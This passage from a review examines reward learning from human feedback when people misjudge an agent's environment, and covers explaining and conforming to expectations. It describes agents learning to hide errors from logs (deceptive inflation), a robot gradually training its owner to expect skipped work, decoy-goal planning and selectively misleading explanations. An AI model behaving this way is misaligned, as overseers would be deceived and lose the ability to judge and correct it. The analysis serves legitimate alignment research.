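Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two main conditions. A reward function must be able to express what the person wants over an unlimited future, and the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They may imagine the wrong dynamics and the wrong policy, as long as they believe that where the agent starts doesn't affect how often it visits each state in the long run. Then some pair of functions, $r$ and $V$, reproduces their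 choices between clips, and the $r$ in any such pair also ranks unlimited futures as the person would.

In the proof, the future that a person imagines after a clip has an average reward per step, $\bar r$. Relative to that average, the clip and the imagined future together are worth the sum of $r - \bar r$ over the clip plus a value for the final state. The person's false beliefs affect both $\bar r$ and the final state's value, but $\bar r$ is the same for every state and action, so subtracting it from every step doesn't change which of two unlimited futures is better.

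Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step can change what an agent does if it is able to stop. In Marklund and Van Roy's simulation, the goal earns 1 point per step and all other states earn 0. People imagine that the robot will reach the goal and stay there, for an average of 1 point per step. Relative to that average, the goal scores 0 and every other state scores −1, so a robot that could switch itself off would do so instead of travelling to the goal.

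The simulation used a grid of 25 cells and two simulated people with the same goal, one of whom believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the opposite side. The program recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, after the researchers removed pairs that ended in the same cell to make the task harder. At four seconds per answer, a person would need almost 17 hours to make that many comparisons. Using only pairs with the same final state made learning faster, especially when the person's values differed widely between states.

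### Believing the clip or believing the theory

This approach works only if people judge a clip by the state it actually ends in. If the supervisor sees the left switch lead to the unsafe state and the right switch lead to the safe one, and judges by those final states, they will favour the right switch despite their false belief.

A person who judges the quality of the decision may still choose the left switch, because they consider the unsafe ending a fluke. The regret model treats people's answers this way, scoring an action by the results the person believes it tends to have, even if the clip shows a different result. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people judge by regret and are wrong about the dynamics, none of the three models the paper considers (summed reward, regret and bootstrapped return) reliably recovers the goal, even with unlimited data. In the treasure grid, a program that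 takes the answers at face value learns a large reward for moving left at the left edge, where the robot just bumps into the wall.

Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. But they had taught participants the rules of the game, and regret and bootstrapped return give the same scores when results are certain, beliefs are correct and both clips start in the same place. The finding therefore doesn't show whether people would trust what a clip shows or their own beliefs when the two conflict. An experimenter could test this by teaching people the wrong rule for a pair of switches and then showing them clips of what the switches really do.

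A clip that contradicts what people believe may also change their minds. Marklund and Van Roy's model doesn't include this effect, although they suggest that it could.

### When the clip hides the outcome

Showing people the outcome helps only if they can see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where people see only part of what an agent did. In its model, a person sees an observation $o$ and forms a belief $B(\xi\mid o)$ about which behaviour $\xi$ produced it. They choose between observations by the usual logistic formula, scoring each by $\mathbb{E}_{B(\cdot\mid o)}[G]$, the average true return $G$ of the behaviours that could have produced it, weighted by that belief.

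In one example, an agent installs software, and the person reads only the log. The agent can run a command that keeps error messages out of the log, so the log is empty both when the agent hides a failure and when it never attempts the installation. Let a failure with visible errors be worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. A person who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an empty log hides a failure values an empty log at −0.6, which is much better than −5. Standard training on this person's choices teaches the agent to hide its failures, as would training on the choices of anyone who put the chance below 5 in 6.

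Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the agent turns on detailed messages, which the person finds tedious. If the person suspects that an empty log means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to print the messages anyway. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. In the opposite error, deceptive inflation, the agent looks better to people because they overestimate it more. Lang and colleagues prove that a suboptimal policy produced by standard training on people's choices must show at least one of these faults when compared with an optimal policy that the training would not have chosen. The proof assumes that what people see depends only on the state of the world.

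If a designer knows what the person believes on seeing each observation, the program can use this to interpret their choices, but it may still be unable to tell some goals apart. For example, a log that reports success looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the person thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it didn't, their choices reveal only the weighted average $0.8a + 0.2b$, where $a$ is the value of an ordinary success and $b$ is the value of a success with errors suppressed. If the average is 5, both values could be 5, or $a$ could be 0 and $b$ could be 25. An agent that learned the second pair of values would suppress errors whenever it could.

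In general, Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde G$ fits all of a person's choices exactly when

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $G'$ is any return function whose average under the person's belief is zero for every observation. In the example, $G'$ subtracts 5 points from an ordinary success and adds 20 to a success with errors suppressed. When $G'$ must be zero everywhere, the choices determine the best policy, and small errors in the designer's account of the person's beliefs cause only small errors in the goal.

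The researchers tried the idea in four simulated settings. Standard training did not find the best policy in any of them. Training that took account of the person's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the choices did not fully determine the goal, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

### Crediting feedback to what the person thinks happened

Nobody forms a probability distribution over everything an agent might have done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, think it more realistic that people notice a few features of a behaviour, such as whether a robot picked something up. In their model, a behaviour $\xi$ has a true amount $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ of each feature $\omega$, but someone who sees the observation $o$ believes the amount is $\epsilon_\omega(o)$. With $R_\omega$ for how much they like the feature,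 the true value of the behaviour and their judgement of it are

$$G(\xi)=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega, \qquad G_O(o)=\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega.$$

They apply this to an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding it and gave positive feedback. A designer who knew what they thought could credit the feedback to grasping rather than hovering.

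The evaluators' beliefs have to vary enough for this to work. If they think the hand both reached and grasped the ball in every successful clip, a score of 1 could mean that reaching and grasping are worth 0.5 each, or that grasping is worth 1 and reaching nothing. The designer cannot tell whether a hand that only reaches the ball deserves any credit. The evaluators' score for a clip in which they can see the hand reach the ball but fail to grasp it would settle the question. Lang and Forré call a model of someone's beliefs complete when no ambiguity of this kind affects any behaviour possible in the environment.

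A designer is unlikely to know exactly which features a person has in mind. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model can replace the true one if it is complete and can represent every goal and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI model, hoping that simple combinations of these match the features people use. The paper is theoretical, so whether this works in practice remains open.

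The program that learns from people's answers can also have an inaccurate model of the world. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) deals with a learner that can't observe the full state and has to estimate it with an imperfect model. Errors in those estimates cause errors in the learned reward, on top of the usual error from having a limited number of answers. Collecting more answers reduces only the usual error, unless it also improves the learner's model.

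### Asking about the world separately

A designer could also measure people's beliefs about the world with a question of its own. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, ask which of two clips is more physically realistic. They fit the answers with the usual formula for comparisons, but the score of a clip is its log probability under a model of the dynamics:

$$\ell(\sigma)=\sum_t \log \hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

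Compared with the surrogate reward for expectations, this keeps the term for the dynamics and drops the one for the policy.

Two routes through a maze illustrate the difference. One takes seven steps, and the other takes three because it goes through a wall. Someone judging which route is better for the task may pick the shorter one, but someone judging which is more realistic should pick the longer one.

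The same question would resolve the ambiguity about the switches. The designer could show the supervisor two animations of the left switch, one where it leads to the safe state and one where it leads to the unsafe state, and ask which is more realistic. A confused supervisor would pick the first. If they also prefer the left switch to the right one, the designer can conclude that they want the agent to be safe.

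Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead use the answers to repair a learned model of the agent's world. An agent can train inside such a model, but it may exploit the model's errors, for instance by planning to walk through walls. The repair treats people's judgements as correct. This is reasonable for walls, which almost everyone knows are solid, but an agent relying on the supervisor's judgements would learn to treat the left switch as safe.

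Learning the dynamics this way also takes a lot of answers. Starting from nothing, the method needed about a million comparisons to do as well as a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer. In mazes of ten by ten cells, 1,600 comparisons raised the accuracy of the model's predictions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent when they focused on situations where the model was uncertain, and to 93.2 per cent when the situations were chosen at random. All the answers came from a program that knew the true dynamics, so the experiments don't show how accurately people judge what is realistic.

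### What a written reward leaves out

When a person writes the reward themselves, the agent has no choices to interpret, only the reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan treat it as the person's attempt to bring about certain outcomes in the world as they understand it. They describe those outcomes with an expectation set, which limits how often the agent may visit particular states. Each element has the form

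$$e=\langle S_e,\ \mathcal O,\ k\rangle,$$

where $S_e$ is a set of states, $\mathcal O$ is a relation such as "less than" or "equal to", and $k$ is a number. The total frequency of visits to the states in $S_e$, with later visits counting for less, must stand in that relation to $k$. The supervisor's expectation set has two elements, $\langle\{\text{safe}\},>,0\rangle$ and $\langle\{\text{unsafe}\},=,0\rangle$.

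"Expectation" here means an outcome that the person wants and believes the reward will bring about. If an owner expects a cleaning robot to run at noon but would rather it ran in the evening, the noon run is not an expectation in this sense. An expectation can cover things the person never thought about while writing the reward. Someone may leave out a penalty for jumping on the table because they assume the robot can't do it, and still want the robot to stay off the table.

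A reward is human-sufficient if, in the world as the person understands it, every policy they think the agent might choose under that reward satisfies the expectation set. A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal under it in the agent's real world violates the expectation set. So a reward can be misspecified even if the person correctly worked out its consequences from what they believed.

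### Why there may be no single correct reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan's first theorem is that, for some pairs of worlds, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. The example with the two switches proves this. Let $r_L$ be the reward for pressing the left switch and $r_R$ the reward for pressing the right one. The supervisor can choose only these two numbers, because the reward depends only on a state and the action taken there, and the agent can't act in either final state.

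If $r_R$ is greater than $r_L$, the supervisor rejects the reward because they predict that the agent will press the right switch, which they believe leads to the unsafe state. Any reward they accept must therefore have $r_L$ at least as large as $r_R$. Pressing the left switch is then an optimal policy, but it actually leads to the unsafe state, so the reward is misspecified. This includes a tie, which the supervisor might accept if they thought the agent would choose the left switch, because one violation by one optimal policy is enough to make the reward misspecified.

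The theorem counts against looking for one true reward behind the one a person wrote. Inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the person really wants, and looks for a reward that suits both the environment the person had in mind and the one the agent is in. In the switch example, no such reward exists. A reward that favours the right switch would produce the outcome the supervisor wants, but the supervisor would consider it a mistake. The expectation set, however, is the same in both worlds.

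The proof depends on the assumption that the supervisor can reward only switch presses. If they could give a point for reaching the safe state, the problem would disappear. They would predict that the agent would press the left switch, and it would press the right one instead, but it would still reach the safe state. The expectation set carries over to the real world because it is about states, and a reward for reaching a state can carry over for the same reason.

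The theorem still matters because people often reward methods as well as results. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite research showing that people build strategies for solving a task into their reward functions. If a person gives a robot points for taking a corridor that they wrongly believe leads somewhere useful, the points will mislead the robot even though the person wanted the right thing.

### Working back from a reward to the outcomes

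Mechergui and Sreedharan developed an algorithm that starts from the written reward and works out which outcomes the person may have had in mind. It assumes that the designer already has a model of how the person thinks the world works, and that the person thinks the agent will follow an optimal policy. It handles only two kinds of expectation: forbidden states, which the agent must never visit, and goal states, which it must visit.

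If an optimal policy in the person's imagined world visits a state, the person can't have meant to forbid that state. Otherwise they would have noticed the problem and changed the reward. Similarly, if an optimal policy in that world avoids a state, that state can't be a goal. So the candidates for forbidden states are those that no optimal policy visits, and the candidates for goals are those that every optimal policy visits. This works better than picking out the states with low and high rewards, because some rewards may describe a strategy, and people leave out states that they think the agent will reach anyway or could never reach.

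The program finds the candidates with linear programming, a standard way of maximising a sum subject to linear constraints. Let $x(s,a)$ be how often a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. To test whether $s_i$ is a candidate forbidden state, the program maximises

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) + \alpha \sum_a x(s_i,a),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that acts as a bonus for visiting $s_i$. One constraint makes the frequencies consistent with the person's imagined dynamics, and another keeps the policy's return equal to the best return possible. If the best solution still never visits $s_i$, no optimal policy does. To test for a goal state, the program looks for an optimal policy that never visits it, and the state is a candidate if none exists.

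The program then switches to the agent's real dynamics and looks for a policy that visits every candidate goal and avoids every candidate forbidden state. If one exists, the agent can follow it without asking any questions. In the switch example, the supervisor's reward makes the safe state a candidate goal and the unsafe state a candidate forbidden state. The agent knows what the switches really do, so it presses the one that leads to the safe state.

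Often no policy satisfies every candidate requirement. The program then looks for the policy that breaks them by the smallest total amount. For each requirement this policy breaks, the program asks the person whether the agent really needs to visit or avoid the state. It makes the requirement absolute if the person says yes, removes it if they say no, and then searches again. As published, the constraint for goal states only requires the visit frequency to be at least 0, which any policy satisfies. For the method to work as described, the minimum has to be a small positive number.

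Suppose a cleaning robot's owner has rewarded it for reaching its dock. The owner thinks the only way there is through the kitchen, but the kitchen is closed and the robot can go through the hallway. In the world the owner imagines, every optimal policy passes through the kitchen and none uses the hallway. The kitchen therefore becomes a candidate goal and the hallway a candidate forbidden state, although the owner doesn't care about either. The program may have to ask about both before it sends the robot down the hallway.

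### How well the algorithm did

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, including mazes, connected rooms and a grid with a moving walkway that the person doesn't know about. Each kind came in four sizes, up to 144 cells. The algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the grid, and asked the most on a walkway grid of 121 cells. Even on the largest grids, it took less than five minutes on average. An earlier method that also asks questions could not solve any of the problems within half an hour.

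They also compared it with a simplified version of inverse reward design, whose policies violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, depending on the grid. As long as its assumptions hold, their own algorithm never returns a policy that violates an expectation, because it keeps asking questions until it finds a suitable policy or stops without one. But the simplified version left out the main step of inverse reward design, working out how probable different reward functions are. It gave a high reward to every candidate goal and a negative one to every candidate forbidden state, and it couldn't ask whether any of them mattered. The comparison therefore shows that asking questions helps, but not how well the original method would have done.

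The algorithm also had a perfect model of the simulated person's mistaken beliefs. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that a designer could learn such a model with methods like Gong and Zhang's, but this would bring back the ambiguity between goals and beliefs. If a program wrongly infers that the supervisor knows what the switches do, it will treat the unsafe state as a candidate goal.

The questions were answered by a program that knew which states were forbidden and which were goals. Real people may answer from the same false beliefs that led them to write the wrong reward. An owner who thinks the kitchen is the only way to the dock may well say the robot needs to go through the kitchen. The algorithm would then treat this as an absolute requirement, find that no policy can meet it and give up, even though the hallway is open. It would be safer to ask whether the owner would mind if the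 robot reached the dock another way.

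## Meeting expectations, correcting them and exploiting them

When an agent has better information than the person watching it, its best behaviour can look like a mistake. The agent can do what the person expects, explain why it is doing something else, or carry on until the person gets used to it. Each option has drawbacks and can leave the person with a false belief about the agent.

### Conforming

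An agent that conforms to a person's expectations doesn't require the person to do anything, but it often performs its task less well. In the car study by Kulkarni and colleagues, the plan chosen for explicability was less efficient than the most efficient plan in 7 of the 13 test problems and equally efficient in the other 6. The delivery robot's explicable plans were less efficient whenever it had cups to carry, because they involved extra trips. Sometimes conforming is impossible, for instance when the person expects the robot to use a corridor that has collapsed.

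Kulkarni and colleagues recommend that a robot conform to the person's expectations when it has no way to communicate, or when the person is busy with something critical and an explanation would distract them. They also suggest that an agent could deliberately do something inexplicable to draw attention to an event. For example, a delivery robot might stop in a doorway to alert people to water on the floor beyond it. This works only if the robot's behaviour is normally unremarkable.

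### Explaining with the fewest facts

The second option is to correct the person's model of the agent. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues worked out how in a 2017 paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, whose title their 2018 user study reused. The robot has a plan $\pi^*$ that is optimal in its own model. An explanation $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of corrections that turns the person's model into a new one, $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$. The explanation is complete if

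$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}},$$

which means that no plan in the corrected model costs less than the robot's. The robot looks for the complete explanation with the fewest corrections. Each correction is a single fact about the starting situation, the goal, or what an action costs, requires or does, and it has to be true in the robot's own model.

Their example is a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which has to carry a block to another place. It topples over if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised, so it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this thinks the tucking is a waste of time. The two models differ in three facts:

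- driving requires a tucked arm
- driving requires a lowered torso
- tucking the arm lowers the torso

The first fact is enough to make the plan look right. But if the person later learns the second fact and still doesn't know the third, they will think the robot forgot to lower its torso, and the plan will look wrong again. Telling the person two facts prevents this, as long as one of them is that tucking the arm lowers the torso. The paper calls such an explanation monotonic, because nothing else the person learns about the robot can undo it.

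To find the shortest explanation, a program starts from the person's model and tries larger and larger sets of corrections, working out the best plan each time. Ten differences between the person's model and the robot's allow 1,024 possible sets. In four block-stacking problems, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. In another test of block-stacking problems with ten differences, the shortest explanations contained only two or three corrections. The researchers created the "human" models by deleting random parts of the robot's model, so these tests measure how the search performs, not whether people understand the explanations.

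The method assumes that the robot knows exactly what the person believes and that the person can work out the best plan from any set of facts. It also treats all facts as equally easy to take in unless the designer weights them differently. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that users value some explanations more than others that are equivalent in theory.

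The 2018 study *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* first tested whether people explain plans in this way. Participants saw a robot's route through a damaged building and marked corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve of them had to convince the teammate that the route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten had the same task but were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimal. Some participants also wrote down how much longer the alternative routes were, which the formal method leaves for the listener to work out.

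### Choosing between explaining and conforming

A robot can also do some of each. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, describe a planner that chooses the plan and the explanation together. The plan has to be optimal in the person's corrected model, but not in the robot's own. Among such plans, the planner minimises

$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha\,\big(C(\pi, \mathcal{M}^R) - C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R}\big),$$

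where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of facts the robot has to explain and the bracket is how much more the plan costs than the robot's best one. The number $\alpha$ does a job similar to $\lambda$ in Explicable Policy Search, but in reverse, since a higher $\alpha$ makes the robot conform less.

In their demonstration, a robot has to photograph something in a building after a disaster, and its commander has only the old map. The corridor the commander expects it to use is blocked. The robot can either clear rubble from another passage or drive through gaps that have opened in the building. The commander will accept the first option as the best plan after hearing one fact, that the corridor is blocked, while the second takes three facts to explain. Suppose clearing the rubble costs 4 units more. The first option then scores $1 + 4\alpha$ and the second 3, so the robot clears the rubble if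 $\alpha$ is below 0.5 and otherwise takes the gaps.

The researchers tested the trade-off on 27 people who played the commander in a game with 12 maps. For each map, the player had to say whether the robot's plan was the best one. They gained 50 points if they were right, lost 20 if they were wrong, and paid 5 for an explanation. The table shows the averages for the three kinds of plan:

| | Facts to explain | Cost of the plan |
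|---|---|---|
| Best plan for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan the player expects | none | 16 |

Most players who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. After a full explanation, the right answer was always that the plan was optimal, so players could have scored well just by agreeing. But some explanations covered only the actions in the plan and could not prove that it was optimal. Players usually answered correctly after those too, which suggests that they were following the explanations.

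Players asked for explanations about as often for the compromise plans as for the robot's best plans. The compromise therefore saved the robot some explaining but did not make its behaviour less puzzling. Players asked less often about the plans they should have expected, but still about a third of the time. The scoring may account for much of this asking. A right answer scored 70 points more than a wrong one and an explanation took off 5 points, so asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. The rules also included a 400-point penalty for approving a plan that the robot could not carry out.

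No such plan appeared. At the end, most players strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased, but they had never had a reason to distrust it. The study shows that people find these explanations convincing. Testing whether explanations help people trust a robot only when they should would require a robot with some bad plans.

### Growing used to an agent

The third option is to let people learn from experience. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, found that people got significantly better at predicting a robot's motion after seeing examples of it, but how much they improved depended on how natural the motion was. Lage and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people can never fully anticipate some behaviour, however many examples they see. Familiarity therefore cannot fully replace designing the behaviour well.

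People also change what they do to suit a machine. In Lee, Dragan and Srinivasa's *Legible User Input for Intent Prediction*, users steered a robot while a simple program predicted what they were aiming for. After brief exposure to the program, they steered in a way that made its predictions significantly better. The program never changed, but a designer who saw only the rising accuracy might well have credited it with the improvement. The improvement was larger when steering took less mental effort.

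Chakraborti and colleagues observed in their survey that research on interpretable behaviour had dealt only with single interactions. They suspected that agents would need to conform less to people's expectations as people got used to the agents' quirks. They did not expect the same decline in the need for behaviour that shows an agent's goal, because even people who know an agent perfectly well have to coordinate with it. The paper on balancing suggests a way to manage people's adjustment to an agent. A robot that has just received a software update could introduce a few of its new manoeuvres at a time and otherwise behave as it did before.

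### Working with someone who is guessing the agent's goal

In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) trained agents to account for what their human partners think the agents are doing. In one of their examples, a person and an AI have to fetch a fire extinguisher and a hydrant, one each, without talking. The person is nearer to the hydrant. If the AI assumes the person will go to the hydrant whatever it does, it has to take the long route to the extinguisher. But if the person watches the AI and adapts, the AI can head for the hydrant and the person will fetch the extinguisher.

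The researchers assumed that people work out a partner's goal $g$ by Bayes' rule:

$$B(g \mid \text{moves so far}) \propto P(g)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

Suppose two goals seem equally likely, and a person would make a certain move 60 per cent of the time when heading for the first and 20 per cent of the time when heading for the second. Seeing that move raises the probability of the first goal from 50 to 75 per cent. Yu and colleagues trained a neural network on the moves of real players instead of assuming that people expect a partner to take the shortest path. The network predicted 79 per cent of new players' moves, compared with 45 per cent for a model in which everyone takes the shortest path.

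They then showed 300 people four to eight of an agent's moves and asked which of two goals it had. People were right only 55 to 60 per cent of the time when the agent had not been trained to reveal its goal. They did better when the agent had earned a bonus in training for moves that revealed its goal, and best when that bonus was calculated using the model of belief based on real players.

In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five agents. A pair earned points if both players reached the same type of goal, such as a star, without colliding. People did significantly better with the agent that had trained with simulated partners who inferred its goal than with any of the others. In simulations, this agent scored 0.77 with a partner who inferred its goal, and the next best agent scored 0.66. With a partner who ignored its goal, it scored 0.58, behind an agent trained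 for that kind of partner (0.63). So its success with people suggests that many of them were inferring its goal from its moves.

The agent's advantage comes from influencing what its partner believes. This is harmless in a game where both players want the same outcome. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed people's beliefs and behaviour would stay stable, which may not hold after long exposure to an AI.

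### When the agent can change what it is judged by

If expectations adapt to behaviour, an agent can score well on expectedness by changing the expectations. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner expects it to clean the bedroom on nine runs out of ten. The designer's reward subtracts points for electricity use and gives none for cleaning the bedroom, so skipping it gains the robot 0.5 points per run. The robot also loses $-\ln p$ points for doing something the owner expected with probability $p$. For a robot that always does the same thing, this is the KL penalty in Explicable Policy Search with $\lambda = 1$.

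Let the owner learn by counting, as if they had already seen nine runs with the bedroom and one without. After $n$ skips in a row, the next one costs the robot

$$\ln \frac{10 + n}{1 + n}$$

points. The first skip costs 2.30, the eleventh 0.60 and the hundred-and-first 0.09. Over ten runs, a robot that always skips the bedroom loses 10.7 more points to surprise than one that always cleans it, and saves only 5 points of electricity. Over 100 runs, it loses 26.6 more points and saves 50. The two are about even at 40 runs. A robot that plans ten runs ahead will clean the bedroom, while one that plans 100 runs ahead will teach the owner to expect a dirty one.

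After those 100 runs, the owner expects the robot to skip the bedroom with probability 0.92. If it had cleaned the bedroom every time, they would expect it to do so again with probability 0.99. The small difference comes only from the owner's initial expectations and would keep shrinking with more runs. In the long run, the penalty discourages the robot from changing its behaviour, almost regardless of whether that behaviour is good or bad.

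This is a calculation, and no experiment described here has shown an agent doing it. Gong and Zhang's agents could not have done it, because the expectations they trained on stayed fixed. The incentive appears if the agent can plan for how its behaviour will affect the owner. Repeated retraining on fresh answers can lead to the same result without any planning, as with the growing share of evening runs.

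An agent can also avoid surprising people by avoiding situations that would reveal their false beliefs. In the rug example, the owner underestimated how often the robot gets stuck, which gave the robot a penalty of 0.83 for crossing. If crossing is worth less than that to the task, the robot stays off the rug. The owner never sees it get stuck, and may buy a second rug for the hallway, where the robot has no way around. A robot that avoids surprises will also make counter-examples rarer. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) argues that people need to see counter-examples to understand how a robot behaves, and notes that they already rarely do.

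Gong and Zhang showed part of this in simulation, where their agent made a detour around the pit. But the simulated person's beliefs never changed, so the experiment could not show whether the detour would keep a real person misinformed.

Chakraborti and colleagues point out that an agent can remain explicable by hiding its unexpected actions, if only visible actions count. Their survey also covers planners that do the reverse of legible planning, keeping as many goals as possible consistent with what the observer sees. Some make a decoy goal look more likely than the real one. So planners can already use a model of the observer to mislead, at least when the designer has asked for it.

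Explanations can also mislead. The 2017 paper requires every correction to be true, and notes that a planner without this requirement could give explanations that are false according to its own model. But true facts can mislead too. When the search robot clears the rubble, it tells the commander only that the expected corridor is blocked. The planner leaves out the rest to keep the explanation short, and the commander may welcome the shorter message. But the commander then wrongly concludes that clearing the rubble is the best plan, when the robot has a better route through the gaps.

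Kulkarni and colleagues suggest, in one line about future work, that an agent could deceive people by conforming to their wrong expectations or reinforcing them, but they did not test this. The search robot comes close to deceiving people in this way without any intention to do so, which makes the possibility easier to take seriously.

### Expectations as a constraint

Designers should still take expectations into account, because people plan around what they expect an agent to do. A driver who sees a self-driving car signal left will leave room on the left, so it is dangerous for the car to then turn right, even if turning right was the better choice. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) found that motion planned only to get the job done can harm coordination, which makes the joint task less efficient and the robot a less welcome partner.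 It also found that people worked more fluently with a robot whose motion made its goal clear than with one whose motion matched their expectations. For close collaboration, showing the goal early therefore seems more useful than moving in the expected way.

Behaving as expected also makes a robot easier to oversee. An owner supervising 100 runs cannot watch them all, but they can look into the two on which the robot did something odd. If it does something odd on 40 runs, they will probably stop checking. The map game offers some support, since players asked for fewer explanations when the plan was the one they should have expected. But people also look less closely at behaviour they expect, so they are likely to miss a harmful action that resembles the routine.

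Both reasons support a limit on surprise more than a reward for being expected. Once a robot is within the limit, it gains nothing by becoming more predictable, so it has less reason to lower anyone's expectations. But the designer has to decide whose expectations count, and from what point in time. Suppose the robot must announce in advance anything that the owner expects with less than 20 per cent probability. It has to announce the first skipped bedroom, at 10 per cent, and the second, at 18 per cent. By the third, the owner's expectation has risen to 25 per cent, and the robot can skip the bedroom without announcing it. The limit prevents this only if the designer measures surprise against what the owner expected at the start, or against the last change the owner agreed to.

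The owner can also expect one thing in the sense of predicting it and another in the sense of holding the robot to it. After the robot has skipped 100 bedrooms, the owner predicts that it will skip the next one, but they may still hold it to cleaning every room, as the box promised. A rule that the robot must not surprise its owner forbids the skipping only if "surprise" means a broken commitment rather than a failed prediction. A designer who wants the rule to cover broken commitments has to record what the robot is supposed to do, because the owner will eventually predict whatever it actually does.
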